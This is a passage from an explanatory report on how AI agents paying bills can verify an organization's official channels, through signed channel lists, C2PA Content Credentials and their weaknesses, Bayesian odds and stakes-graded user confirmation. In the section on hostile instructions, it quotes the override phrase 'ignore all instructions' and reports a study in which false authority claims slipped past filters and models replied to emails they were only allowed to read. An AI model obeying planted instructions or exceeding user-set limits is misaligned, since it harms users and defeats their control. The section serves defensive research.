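Phone numbers have no profile page that could link back. The agent could call the listed number and ask whether it has reached Northfield Water, but a scammer would say yes too. For the support number, the agent has to rely on the utility's list alone.

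### A key on the same website

A signature gives little protection against someone who breaks into the utility's website if the site also hosts the public key. The intruder can generate a new key pair, replace the public key, change the support number and sign the new list. An agent that downloads both files will find that the new list's signature is valid.

The same problem affects documents that contain their own key. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) proposes an identity document for agents that includes a public key, an expiry date and the document owner's signature. Prakash argues that the signature reveals tampering even if someone has compromised the domain that hosts the document. That holds if the visitor already knows the genuine key, but a first-time visitor has only the key in the document, which the intruder may have replaced. AIP also allows a public key to serve as the identifier, in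 which case a visitor who has the right identifier can detect a replaced key.

The utility can better protect its list by keeping the private key off the web server and also publishing the public key somewhere else, such as in a DNS record with DNSSEC. An agent that has paid before can compare the key with the one it saved. A list forged by an intruder who controls only the website would then fail the check. Someone who stole the utility's registrar account could still fool an agent visiting for the first time.

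Some organizations may sign their agent cards with keys copied from published technical examples. The private halves of those keys are also public, so anyone can use them to forge a card. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, the documentation for a website-testing tool, includes a check for such keys.

### Old lists

A signature on a list remains valid even after the information in the list becomes outdated. If Northfield Water gives up its support number in January and a scammer later gets it, the December list will still have a genuine signature. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for connecting agents across organizations, therefore lets an agent use a listed endpoint only to prepare a connection. Before using the endpoint itself, the agent has to check the domain and certificate again and confirm that the endpoint is still in service.

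An attacker can also supply an old list on purpose. Pothapala and colleagues conclude that a signed file served over HTTPS would nearly be enough for their purposes. Their main objection is that whoever serves the file can silently go back to an earlier version. The example list is numbered so that an agent that has seen list 42 can reject list 41, but an agent visiting for the first time can't tell that a newer list exists. A public log of every version would help, as would a blockchain, which Pothapala and colleagues chose.

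An expiry date limits how long an old list remains usable. Raskar and colleagues propose between one and six hours for stable endpoints, and as little as 30 seconds for endpoints that change constantly. A utility's phone number changes so rarely that a month might be short enough, with the status page covering emergencies. Very short periods require software to sign new lists automatically, so the private key has to be on a computer connected to the internet, where an intruder is more likely to reach it.

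None of the 14 fields in A2A's card format is an expiry date. The specification forbids using an expired or revoked key, but its checking steps don't include a way to find out whether the organization has revoked one. A card could therefore keep passing the checks long after the organization had replaced it. When a document does include expiry dates, the agent has to check all of them. For example, Prakash's sample document expires on June 22, 2026, but the only key it lists expires three weeks earlier.

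Expiry dates also cause failures. The sample credentials in the domain linkage specification expired on December 4, 2025. If a small utility forgot to renew its list, agents would start rejecting its real phone number, and the person responsible might not know why.

### Missing channels

An agent can be fairly confident in a channel that appears on a current, authentic list, but it can conclude much less from a channel's absence. For example, Northfield Water may have hired ClearBill Services to collect payments and forgotten to add ClearBill's page. Northfield may also run a genuine account for job applicants that it never thought to include.

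The organization may even leave something out deliberately. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), a draft that has since been replaced, proposed Agent Cards that let an organization reveal only selected parts. The visitor could check the signature on the parts it received, but an endpoint might be missing just because the organization had chosen not to show it.

The "complete_for" field in the example is meant to show that the list includes every authorized payment page, so an agent could reject a site like Doxo's that isn't on it. The field doesn't cover phone numbers, so the utility may have others that aren't listed. The advertising industry's ads.txt has the same rule, so buyers know that a seller missing from the file is unauthorized. Organizations have no common vocabulary for stating that their lists of payment pages, support numbers or accounts are complete.

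Even with a shared term, a mistake in a list declared complete would do more harm than a mistake in an ordinary one. If Northfield Water declared its list of payment pages complete but left out ClearBill, agents would refuse a page that the utility had told customers to use. The utility would have to update the list whenever it changed suppliers, ideally before sending the first bill with the new address.

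## Content Credentials and the origin of media

Northfield Water might announce a new payment account in a video or a PDF letter, and an agent may find a copy on social media or in the user's inbox, with no link to the utility's website. Content Credentials are signed records attached to files like these that identify who or what made and edited them. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

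An agent can learn from a file's Content Credentials which camera or program signed it and, if the publisher has added its identity, which organization published it. Neither fact establishes whether a payment account mentioned in the file is official today.

### What a manifest contains

C2PA (2026), in version 2.3 of its technical specification, calls the record a manifest. Northfield Water's video might carry one like this, much simplified:

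```
assertions
  actions:   recorded with a camera; captions added
  hash:      (digest of the video)
  identity:  Northfield Water (optional)
claim:       (digest of each assertion; name of the editing program)
signature:   (made with the editing program's key)
timestamp:   2026-12-01
```

Each assertion is a statement about the video. The claim lists the assertions with a digest of each, and the signature covers the claim, so changing any assertion causes a check to fail.

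The hash ties the manifest to the video. Because the manifest usually sits inside the video file, the editing program leaves the manifest's bytes out of the hash. In one example from the specification, the hash skips 4,213 bytes starting at byte 9,960. Programs may also leave out other metadata, such as where a photo was taken. Anyone can then change that metadata, and the hash will still match.

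An agent's software would check the manifest like this:

1. It compares each assertion with its digest in the claim.
2. It checks the signature with the public key in the signer's certificate.
3. It follows the certificate back to a CA on the C2PA Trust List, which covers CAs that issue certificates to cameras, programs and services.
4. It checks the timestamp, in which a separate service confirms that the signature existed at a certain time. That service's certificate must lead to a second trust list.
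5. It looks for evidence that the CA has revoked the signer's certificate.
6. It computes the video's digest and compares it with the one in the manifest.

The specification defines three possible results when checking a manifest. A manifest is "well-formed" if it follows the format, "valid" if the signature also verifies and nobody has altered the manifest, and "trusted" if the signer's certificate also leads to an accepted certificate authority. A scammer can issue their own certificate and produce a valid manifest, so an agent should insist on a trusted one.

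The specification also lets users keep an "address book" of certificates they have decided to trust. An agent could use this like a saved domain, but it would have the same difficulty deciding whether to trust an entry the first time.

### Who signs

A trusted signature usually identifies a product. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* says that since version 2.0 the standard has focused on "machine" identity, meaning the application, service or device that made or changed the file. If Northfield Water edits its video in a popular program, the signature shows that the program produced the manifest. A scammer who edits a fake announcement in the same program gets the same kind of signature.

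The utility's name may also appear among the assertions. But the standard separates assertions that the signing program creates from those it gathers from elsewhere, and it doesn't attribute the gathered ones to the program. A publisher's name is therefore weak evidence without the publisher's own signature.

C2PA recommends specifications from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) for organizations that want to identify themselves. In CAWG's identity assertion, the named person or organization adds a separate signature that covers the specific file, so a scammer can't move it to a different video. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* treats this signature as independent evidence, in addition to the program's signature.

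An organization can sign with its own certificate, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions* suggests for large organizations such as news publishers. SSL.com, which sells certificates, says in *C2PA* that software can check such a certificate against a list of verified news publishers or against Mozilla's list of trusted CAs. A water company isn't a news publisher, so it would need to use Mozilla's list or another list that the agent's software accepts.

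The other route is an "identity claims aggregator", a company that checks someone's websites, social media accounts or documents and signs a summary for each file. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's documentation, one type of entry means the creator has proved control of a specific domain. An agent would still have to compare that domain with northfieldwater.example, since the owner of a lookalike domain can get the same kind of entry.

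Paquin's draft *Web Domain Trust Anchor proposal* would do without the aggregator. The utility would publish its signing certificate in a file on its website, and the agent would check that the certificate in the video also appeared in that file. Paquin writes that someone who took over the domain could block verification but couldn't sign files on behalf of the real owner. An intruder couldn't use the owner's existing key, but could sign files with a new key and publish its certificate on the website. A signed list has the same weakness if its key is on the same website.

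CAWG is still working on this problem. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Creator Assertions* page lists a profile for organizations' identities among the group's projects, along with a task force on the vLEI, the signed version of the Legal Entity Identifier.

### A signed video about a new payment account

Suppose the utility's video passes every check, includes an identity assertion for northfieldwater.example, and tells customers to pay into a new bank account. The agent can infer that someone with the utility's signing key endorsed this exact video. This is strong evidence that the statement comes from the utility, but an employee may have signed it by mistake, or a thief may have stolen the key. Before paying, the agent should look for the new account on the utility's current list of channels. If the list still names only pay.northfieldwater.example, the agent can pay there or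 ask the user.

If the credential identifies only an editing program, the agent can't tell from it whether the utility was involved. The information the program recorded about the video could also be wrong. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a manifest can attribute an image to a human and pass its cryptographic checks even if an AI model made the image.

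A camera's signature can rule out some fakes. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, which covers only still images as of December 2026, can check that the camera photographed a real, three-dimensional subject and not a screen. A photo of an actor in a Northfield Water uniform would still pass this check.

### The same video without its credentials

If a customer reposts the video and the platform removes the manifest, the agent can't infer that the video is fake, because platforms do this to most files. A Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database describes a test in which journalists uploaded a video with Content Credentials to several social media platforms. None of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

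Screenshots and re-encoding also remove credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Credentials add tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, by software engineer Sean Goedecke's estimate, which gives platforms a financial reason not to keep them. Many files never had credentials. By July 2026, IPTC, the news industry's standards body, had found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) in its running count, *C2PA content credentials*.

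The agent can't infer that the video is genuine either. If a scammer replaces the account number in a signed video, the hash check will fail, but the scammer can avoid this by deleting the manifest. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without Content Credentials, and says it doesn't want a two-tier system in which people always trust such files less.

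C2PA handles missing manifests with a watermark hidden in the video or a fingerprint computed from what it shows. Software can use either to find the original manifest in an online database. Both match less exactly than a hash because they have to survive compression, and *Authenticated Contradictions* warns that attackers can craft a file that matches someone else's manifest. An agent that recovers a manifest this way should therefore look for the original video on the utility's website instead of relying on the copy.

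Some platforms read the credentials and display their own label, but labeling is inconsistent. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* describes a March 2026 study by the publication Indicator, in which Instagram recognized some of Meta AI's images as AI-generated while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta AI marks its images with ordinary metadata, whereas OpenAI and Google use C2PA. A label may be missing only because the platform didn't check for that kind of mark.

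### A genuine video from last year

Suppose that in early 2025 Northfield Water published a signed video telling customers to pay through its contractor, ClearBill. ClearBill has since closed and let its domain lapse. A scammer now buys the domain and reposts the video unchanged.

The manifest can still pass every check, because C2PA intends a timestamped manifest to remain valid indefinitely. That makes sense for a news photograph but not for payment instructions. The agent can infer only that the utility once made this announcement.

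The timestamp isn't a reliable guide to the video's age, because it shows only that the signature existed by a certain time, and the signature may be much older. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that someone can replace a timestamp without detection, because the timestamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. A scammer could ask a timestamping service to stamp the old signature today, and the video would appear new as long as the signer's certificate hadn't expired.

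The specification also lets the signing program record the time inside the signed data, where a stranger can't change it. An agent that trusts the signer should prefer that date if there is one. Even then, it needs the utility's current list to check whether the instructions still apply.

A genuine file can also fail verification. Without a timestamp, its manifest stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State. The image passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

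### Bills, letters and web pages

Most of what an agent reads before paying a bill is text. Under C2PA's older guidance, manifests for text went in a separate database because text files had no place to embed them. In February, C2PA (2026) announced that version 2.3 of its specification had extended manifests to plain text documents. The specification also covers PDFs, so Northfield Water could send its $84.20 bill as a PDF with a manifest, and the agent could check that nobody had changed the payment details in transit.

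PDFs have their own digital signatures, and HTTPS and DKIM already protect web pages and email. Content Credentials would be most useful for a document that someone downloads and forwards. If a scammer types a false account number into a copy of a letter and sends it as a new document, the agent will find only that it has no Content Credentials manifest.

Text also remains a smaller part of this work than pictures and sound. The 2026 report *Media Integrity and Authentication* defines "media" as images, audio or video.

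### The Nikon Z6III

A trusted signature can be misleading if the product that makes it has a flaw. On August 27, 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. About a week later, photographer Adam Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes. Horshack put a memory card holding an image from another camera into the Z6III and used its multiple-exposure mode to combine that image with a black frame shot with the lens cap on. The camera signed the result, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker accepted it.

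heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* notes that Horshack didn't have to break the camera's cryptography. He later used the same flaw to get a signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

Nikon suspended the service, but that only stopped cameras from getting new certificates. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces the company's message to customers about revoking the certificates it had already issued. Golaszewski and colleagues say the revocation took place in November 2025. When they tested the AI image in 2026, Adobe's Inspect tool still displayed the signature as valid. Another checker, Verifieddit, displayed it as invalid, but neither tool indicated that Nikon had revoked the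 certificate.

The standard's handling of revocation helps explain this. Before signing, the signing product should request its certificate's status from the CA and attach the response to the manifest. If the certificate is revoked later, the attached response will still show it as good, and according to Golaszewski and colleagues, the program that checks the file doesn't have to request a new one. C2PA also forbids signing products from using lists of revoked certificates, which it considers too large and slow to download. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that such lists protect privacy better than separate queries to a CA, and that checking for revocation is essential. An agent about to make a payment should request the current status from the CA, if the certificate gives the address for this check.

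### Other criticisms and C2PA's answers

Golaszewski and colleagues, one of whom works at the US National Security Agency, also changed the GPS location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. The phone had left the location out of the hash, and a checking program displayed the false location without a warning. The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures or legal evidence. Paying a household bill involves less money, but an agent that wrongly relied on C2PA might repeat the mistake for thousands of users.

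C2PA's documents answer some of these points. The explainer states that provenance alone can't show whether content is true. In a white paper, C2PA (2025) distinguishes the specification from the products that implement it, and describes a conformance program for those products that started in late 2025. This is a reasonable answer to the Nikon case, where the camera signed something it shouldn't have, but a poor one to replaceable timestamps, because they come from the specification's design. Golaszewski and colleagues also object that the program relies largely on companies' reports about their own products, without examining how the products work.

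Golaszewski and colleagues say that C2PA version 2.3, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro each included some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns.

Privacy groups worry that credentials may identify people who want to stay anonymous. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, recounts a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but her C2PA-enabled software asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. The World Privacy Forum warns that actual products could override the privacy protections in C2PA's guidance. To address this worry, C2PA leaves personal and organizational identity out of the core standard. That protects the filmmaker, but it also means an agent will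 often find a trusted manifest that doesn't name a publisher.

### Marking AI content, and marking official content

New laws encourage companies to mark media made with AI, but these marks don't identify official announcements. *Drupal and C2PA* (Pagano, 2026), a guide for website developers, explains that the EU's AI Act requires publishers to display a visible label, and that a C2PA signature is extra evidence. Masnick reports that the EU's rules also led Anthropic to add watermarks to AI-generated text. An agent that treated an AI label as a sign of fraud would reject a genuine Northfield Water video that used an AI voice, and accept a fake announcement that a scammer filmed with a real actor.

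In October 2026, the British government began a trial of Content Credentials to mark some of its official digital content. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* tells people they can check this content to see "whether it came from an official government channel". It suggests using Adobe's Inspect tool, which had accepted the revoked Nikon certificate.

A Content Credential that includes the government's verified identity can show that an image originally came from the government, but not that the account or website where it now appears is official. An impostor can post a genuine signed image beside a false phone number, and the image will still pass every check.

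C2PA lets organizations define their own assertions, so Northfield Water could put its payment page in a video's signed manifest. But a manifest can stay valid for years after a payment page has changed, so the agent would do better to get Northfield Water's list of channels from northfieldwater.example.

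## Deciding whether to act on a verified, missing or outdated statement

An agent that looks on northfieldwater.example for a signed list of channels will probably find none, because few organizations publish one. The bill is still due on 20 December, so the agent has to decide whether to pay without a list. Even if there is a list, it may be out of date, or a thief may control the site.

### How much a missing statement matters

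Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that a payment page is genuine divided by the chance that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × (share of genuine pages with this evidence ÷ share of impostors' pages with it)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally common among genuine and impostor pages has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds.

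Suppose 98% of the payment pages an agent considers are genuine, which makes the odds 98 to 2, or 49. Suppose also that 5% of genuine organizations publish a statement that impostors can't, such as a list naming the page on a domain the agent has already matched to the organization. The agent looks for the statement and finds nothing. The same would happen with 95% of genuine pages and all of the impostors' pages, so the ratio is 0.95:

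49 × 0.95 = 46.55, and 46.55 / 47.55 = 97.9%

The missing statement has hardly changed the agent's estimate. If 95% of genuine organizations published one, only 5% would lack it, and its absence would matter much more:

49 × 0.05 = 2.45, and 2.45 / 3.45 = 71%

An agent could simply refuse whenever the statement is missing. Out of 1,000 pages, 980 of them genuine, the results would be:

| | 5% of organizations publish | 95% of organizations publish |
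|---|---|---|
| Impostors refused | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Genuine pages refused | 931 of 980 (95%) | 49 of 980 (5%) |
| Chance that a refused page is genuine | 97.9% | 71% |

The rule stops every impostor in both cases, but at 5% adoption it also makes the agent useless.

The 98% is an assumption, and the real share depends on how the agent found the page. For a link in an unexpected email, it might be 50%. A missing statement would then lower the estimate to 48.7% if adoption is 5%, and to 4.8% if adoption is 95%. The organization's history also matters. If Northfield Water published a list every month until November, a missing December list is more suspicious than if it had never published one. If the utility has a current list that it declares complete and a page is not on it, the list itself is evidence against that page.

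Google waited until HTTPS was widely used before making Chrome warn by default about sites without it. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that from version 154, due in October 2026, Chrome would ask the user's permission before a first visit to any public site without HTTPS. By 2020, HTTPS had already reached 95% to 99% of page visits in Chrome, according to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*. In Google's experiment, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, as PPC Land's *Chrome enforces secure connections by default in October 2026* reported. Signed lists of an organization's channels are far less common than HTTPS was when Google announced the change.

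### Why a valid certificate barely changes the odds

Impostors can easily get certificates for their own domains. Around 2020, Digital Transactions reported that 77.6% of phishing sites used HTTPS, up from just over 10% three years earlier. If 99% of genuine sites use it, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.776, or about 1.28. Finding a valid certificate would then raise the agent's estimate that the site is genuine from 98% to 98.4%.

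The effect is probably smaller now. *PhiShark2026* (Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 33,387 scans of phishing sites, notes that modern phishing pages routinely have valid certificates, often free ones. An agent should still refuse to send a password without HTTPS, but a valid certificate isn't evidence that the site belongs to the utility.

A scammer can also sign a lookalike domain's DNS records and enforce DMARC on its email, so these checks have likelihood ratios near 1 too. Multiplying several such ratios gives another number near 1. To change the odds much, the agent needs evidence that an impostor can't easily produce.

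### Five links and the cost of a mistake

Before paying, the agent has to identify the organization, its domain, the source of the statement, the official channel and the authority behind the request. Suppose each answer has a 99% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are right is:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.951

So about one payment in 20 would rest on at least one wrong answer. It makes sense to improve the least certain answer first. If the agent had only a 90% chance of choosing the right Northfield Water, the chance that every answer is right would be 86.5%. A perfect signature check would raise that to 87.3%, while asking the user which town the bill is for could raise it to about 95%.

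How certain an agent should be before acting depends on how much the user could lose. A 2.1% chance of sending $84.20 to an impostor is an expected loss of $1.77. At a 29% chance, the expected loss is about $24, and for a $5,000 transfer, even a 2.1% chance brings it to $105. Asking the user takes perhaps half a minute. Some users would accept an expected loss of $1.77 to avoid the interruption, but few would accept $105. The agent also has to consider whether a bank could reverse the payment and whether the impostor would get a password or card number, which could lead to further losses.

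### Valid statements that still mislead

Even a genuine statement can lead an agent to the wrong place. Each kind of failure needs a different control.

A list's expiry date guards against outdated numbers. The agent should treat an expired list like a missing one and look for a newer version. A revoked list is worse because the utility has told everyone to stop relying on it, so the agent should not use it even if its expiry date is months away.

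If the status page won't load, the agent can't find out whether the utility has revoked a list. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes software that blocks an agent's action by default when a check fails with an error. Blocking is sensible for a payment, although it lets anyone who can make the status page unreachable delay the payment. It would be needlessly strict for looking up the utility's opening hours.

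An unexpired message can still mislead if someone sends it again. If the utility's signed bill arrives twice, both copies pass the signature check and the agent could pay $84.20 twice. It should keep a record of bill numbers and pay each bill once. Login systems prevent such replays by using a new random challenge for each login, as *Why Phishing Resistance Works* explains. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design for agents' login keys, adds a counter that must increase with every signature. If the counter doesn't increase, someone may have copied the key.

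A thief who has taken over the official site can publish a fresh, unexpired list with a new bank account on it. The agent then needs to confirm the account through a channel the thief doesn't control, such as the phone number on an old paper bill. Confirming every payment this way would be slow, so the agent can do it only when the domain, payee or bank account changes. The same precaution helps against fraudulent emails that ask for transfers. APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, reported that one member saw 136% more of these attacks in the last quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before.

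A spending limit reduces the loss if all of these checks fail. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a token that an agent can give a seller instead of card details. The token works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time, and the agent can revoke it. According to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*, it stops working once the seller has charged the full amount. With a token for $84.20, a thief who controlled the utility's billing system couldn't collect a $400 deposit as well. The limit doesn't stop the agent from naming the wrong seller.

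### When the sender lacks authority

In Infoblox's hypothetical story, Acme's agent awarded an order to Beacon, a pump manufacturer, without permission to do so. A spending limit wouldn't have helped Beacon, because it was the seller. Beacon claims in court that the agent had apparent authority, but Infoblox doesn't say who wins. Beacon argues that an award from an agent at Acme's official address should bind Acme, just as an email from "Jane Smith, Acme procurement manager" would.

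Acme had two procurement agents on agents.acme.com, at /procurementagent and /procurementagent2. Ordinary DNS records describe hosts, not the pages on them, so they couldn't show what each agent was allowed to do. Infoblox's solution is to publish a DNS record for each agent that leads to a card listing the agent's permissions. The first agent's card lists "canBindContracts: false" and "canAcceptBids: false", and says the agent may not receive detailed pricing. Beacon's software could have read this card, searched Acme's catalog and found the second agent, which was allowed to finalize bids.

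Infoblox uses the story to promote DNS-AID, but the useful evidence is Acme's statement of the agent's limits, which Acme could publish without DNS-AID. The statement helps only if Acme keeps it accurate and Beacon checks it before shipping. A published limit might also weaken Beacon's argument in court, since Beacon could have read it.

Ganesan proposes a more formal permission called a mandate, which a named person signs. It lists the services an agent may use, the actions it may take, which actions need fresh approval and when the permission ends. If the agent hands work to another agent, it can pass on only the same permissions or narrower ones. Ganesan designed mandates for agents that log in to services, but Acme's agent could attach a similar permission to an award.

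Without such a statement, Beacon should confirm a large award with someone who has authority, using contact details from earlier orders. In Infoblox's story, Acme no longer has a person to call, but Beacon could still limit its risk by shipping a few pumps first and waiting for Acme's distributor to confirm the order. For the same reason, an agent shouldn't pay an unexpected $400 deposit just because a real employee of the utility asked for it by email.

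### Hostile instructions in signed content

A signature or an HTTPS connection protects a whole page, including text that the organization didn't write. Parker (2025) warns in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that hostile instructions can appear in user reviews and in material a page displays from other sites. Someone could use a review on Northfield Water's site to tell agents that the utility now takes payments elsewhere, and HTTPS would deliver the review unaltered.

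Filters can catch crude commands such as "ignore all instructions", but a false claim of permission can look like ordinary business. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, created 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair claimed authority, for example by stating that company policy had already authorized the user's assistant to reply, while the other made a neutral request. Two filters built to detect hostile instructions did little better than chance at telling them apart, and one did slightly worse.

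The researchers also tested what a model did when the user allowed it only to read the emails. Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. A version trained to resist hostile instructions did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claims raised the reply rates only slightly, so the larger problem was that the models exceeded the limits the user had set.

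Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can block every false claim without also blocking some true ones. For payments, blocking some true claims is often acceptable. An agent can use an email to learn that a bill may have changed, but before paying, it should get permission from the user or from a check the email can't influence.

### Leaving the comparison to ordinary code

Password managers and passkeys already keep the decision about where to send a login away from anyone a convincing page might fool. A password manager offers a saved login on the site it belongs to. A passkey replaces the password with a key pair. As web.dev's *Manage passkeys across multiple domains and apps with RP ID* explains, the browser ties the passkey to a domain and blocks its use outside that scope. A user who believes northfieldwater-billpay.example is genuine still can't use the utility's passkey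 there.

The signature alone wouldn't provide this protection, because an attacker could trick users into signing a challenge for the wrong website (Trail of Bits, *The cryptography behind passkeys*, 2025). The browser prevents this by checking the domain and putting the site's full address in the signed data. The utility's server has to check that address too, because a passkey for northfieldwater.example can work on subdomains, including one that a stranger has taken over. One-time codes are weaker. FIDO Alliance's *Passkeys The Journey to Prevent Phishing Pt1* (2025) notes that users can type them into a phishing site however they receive them.

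Some agents can already use a password manager. When Anthropic's Claude needs to sign in, 1Password suggests a saved login whose web address matches the site and asks the user to approve it. It then fills in the login while Claude stops reading the page, so the model never receives the password. The user can search for a different login instead, which helps when a saved address is out of date but would also let a deceived user choose the wrong site. Keeping the password hidden matters because some browsers that agents control can read passwords a page has masked, according to the University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*.

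1Password's integration with Claude doesn't yet support passkeys, which normally require a person to touch a sensor or take a similar step. Ganesan proposes keys that an agent could use without this step for routine actions. The program running the agent would read the domain from the live connection, so the model could request a login but couldn't choose which domain the signature was for. Ganesan hasn't built a full version.

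1Password won't fill a login into a part of a page that comes from a different site, but it will fill card details there, because many shops split their payment forms between several sites. An agent paying by card therefore needs its own check on who will receive the money.

In CredLeakBench, the rule to release data only on official domains was an instruction that the model could ignore. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar instead tested a program that checks each action before it happens (*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, 2026). The program compares the action with what the user's task allows, so it doesn't need to recognize an attack. The researchers planted hostile instructions in the material that two small open models read. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of the runs, but the program let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. The attacks didn't adapt to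 the defense, and stronger models might propose fewer bad actions.

The code has to be written carefully. Of 33 successful forms of attack, 27 would have passed a check that only listed permitted tools, 18 would have passed simple checks on addresses and other details, and only one would have passed the strictest program. A program that checks whether a domain ends in "northfieldwater.example" will accept notnorthfieldwater.example, which anyone could register. One that looks for the utility's domain at the start of an address will accept https://northfieldwater.example@billpay.example, which leads to billpay.example. The program should extract the host name with a standard tool and compare it label by label with the utility's domain.

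*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends strictly enforcing rules that have concrete definitions instead of relying on prompts, which it calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. Code can check whether two domains match, a list has expired or a bill exceeds $100, but working out which Northfield Water the user meant may require a model's judgment or a question to the user.

### A procedure graded by stakes

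The checks in the table become stricter as the possible mistakes become more serious. An agent that applied the same checks to every action would either read web pages very slowly or make payments too easily. The agent's program should enforce the checks so that the model can't skip one.

| Action | What the program requires | If a needed statement is missing or expired | When to ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|
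| Read a public page | No proof of who runs it | Treat the contents as unconfirmed | Never |
| Ask a general question by phone or email | Contact details from a domain matched to the organization | Look for another source, and share no account details | If sources disagree |
| Log in or share personal data | HTTPS and the exact saved host name | Don't send the data | At the first login, or if the domain changes |
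| Pay a known payee | Unchanged payment details, an unpaid bill and an amount within the user's limit | Compare the saved details with a recent bill | If anything has changed or the amount is over the limit |
| Pay a new payee | The checks above, with confirmation through a second channel in place of saved details | Use a paper bill or a known phone number | Before paying |
| Make an irreversible payment | The same checks, plus a fresh check for revocation and second-channel confirmation every time | Stop | Every time |

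If the user has never paid Northfield Water through the agent, the $84.20 bill belongs in the row for new payees. The agent can take the domain from the photographed paper bill, open the website there over HTTPS, and follow its payment link. It can then compare the account number and amount with the paper bill, which serves as the second channel. The utility's lack of a signed list needn't stop the payment, but the agent should ask the user before paying. In January, it can pay without asking if nothing has changed and the amount is within the user's limit.

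Google uses a simpler version of this approach in Chrome. Parker describes a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, that the agent can't visit unless the user confirms. Chrome also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, and the agent is supposed to pause before purchases, payments and messages. The design distinguishes between sites the agent may only read and sites where it may also click and type, although the first version tracked only the second group.

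The agent should ask the user early enough for the answer to be useful. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming intermediate steps reduced task completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. An agent paying a bill could ask once it has chosen the payee, before it fills in the form.

The request should give the organization, domain, amount and reason for asking in plain language. "Pay $84.20 to a new bank account for Northfield Water? I couldn't confirm the change" is more useful than "Continue?" If the user doesn't answer, the agent should pause, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. The approval should apply only to that payment. In Ganesan's design, the user signs a digest of the exact action, so nobody can reuse the approval for a different one.

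### Approving by habit

Asking users a question protects them only if they read it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products asked users to approve actions as they came up. They argue that users must stay involved because only users know what they want, but that frequent requests wear users down.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also gave 1,053 paid testers a session in which it had replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated model-based check blocked 89% of the same commands.

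Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with that automated check. The testers knew they were in a test, and people may be more careful with their own money. Still, the decline over a session suggests that repeated requests make people less attentive. Some users stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do.

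Repeated requests also give an attacker more chances. A user who catches 90% of bad requests has about an 88% chance of approving at least one of 20 bad requests. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, human approval without a program's checks failed against an agent that kept asking. Having the program refuse automatically after a set number of requests limited the damage. An agent could apply such a cap to each bill. It could also refuse to pay a site that the utility's complete list excludes, instead of asking the user to approve it.

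Users are also more careful when a request covers a larger decision. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. One question about the payee and amount may therefore work better than separate questions about opening the site, logging in and pressing the payment button.

Until signed statements are common, a changed bank account or an unfamiliar domain is a better reason for the agent to interrupt the user than a missing statement. If the agent asked whenever a statement was missing, then at 5% adoption it would ask about 951 of the 1,000 pages in the earlier example, and only 20 of those would be impostors. Users would soon learn to approve without reading. At 95% adoption it would ask about 69 pages, and more than a quarter would be impostors.

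## Who controls the points on which verification depends

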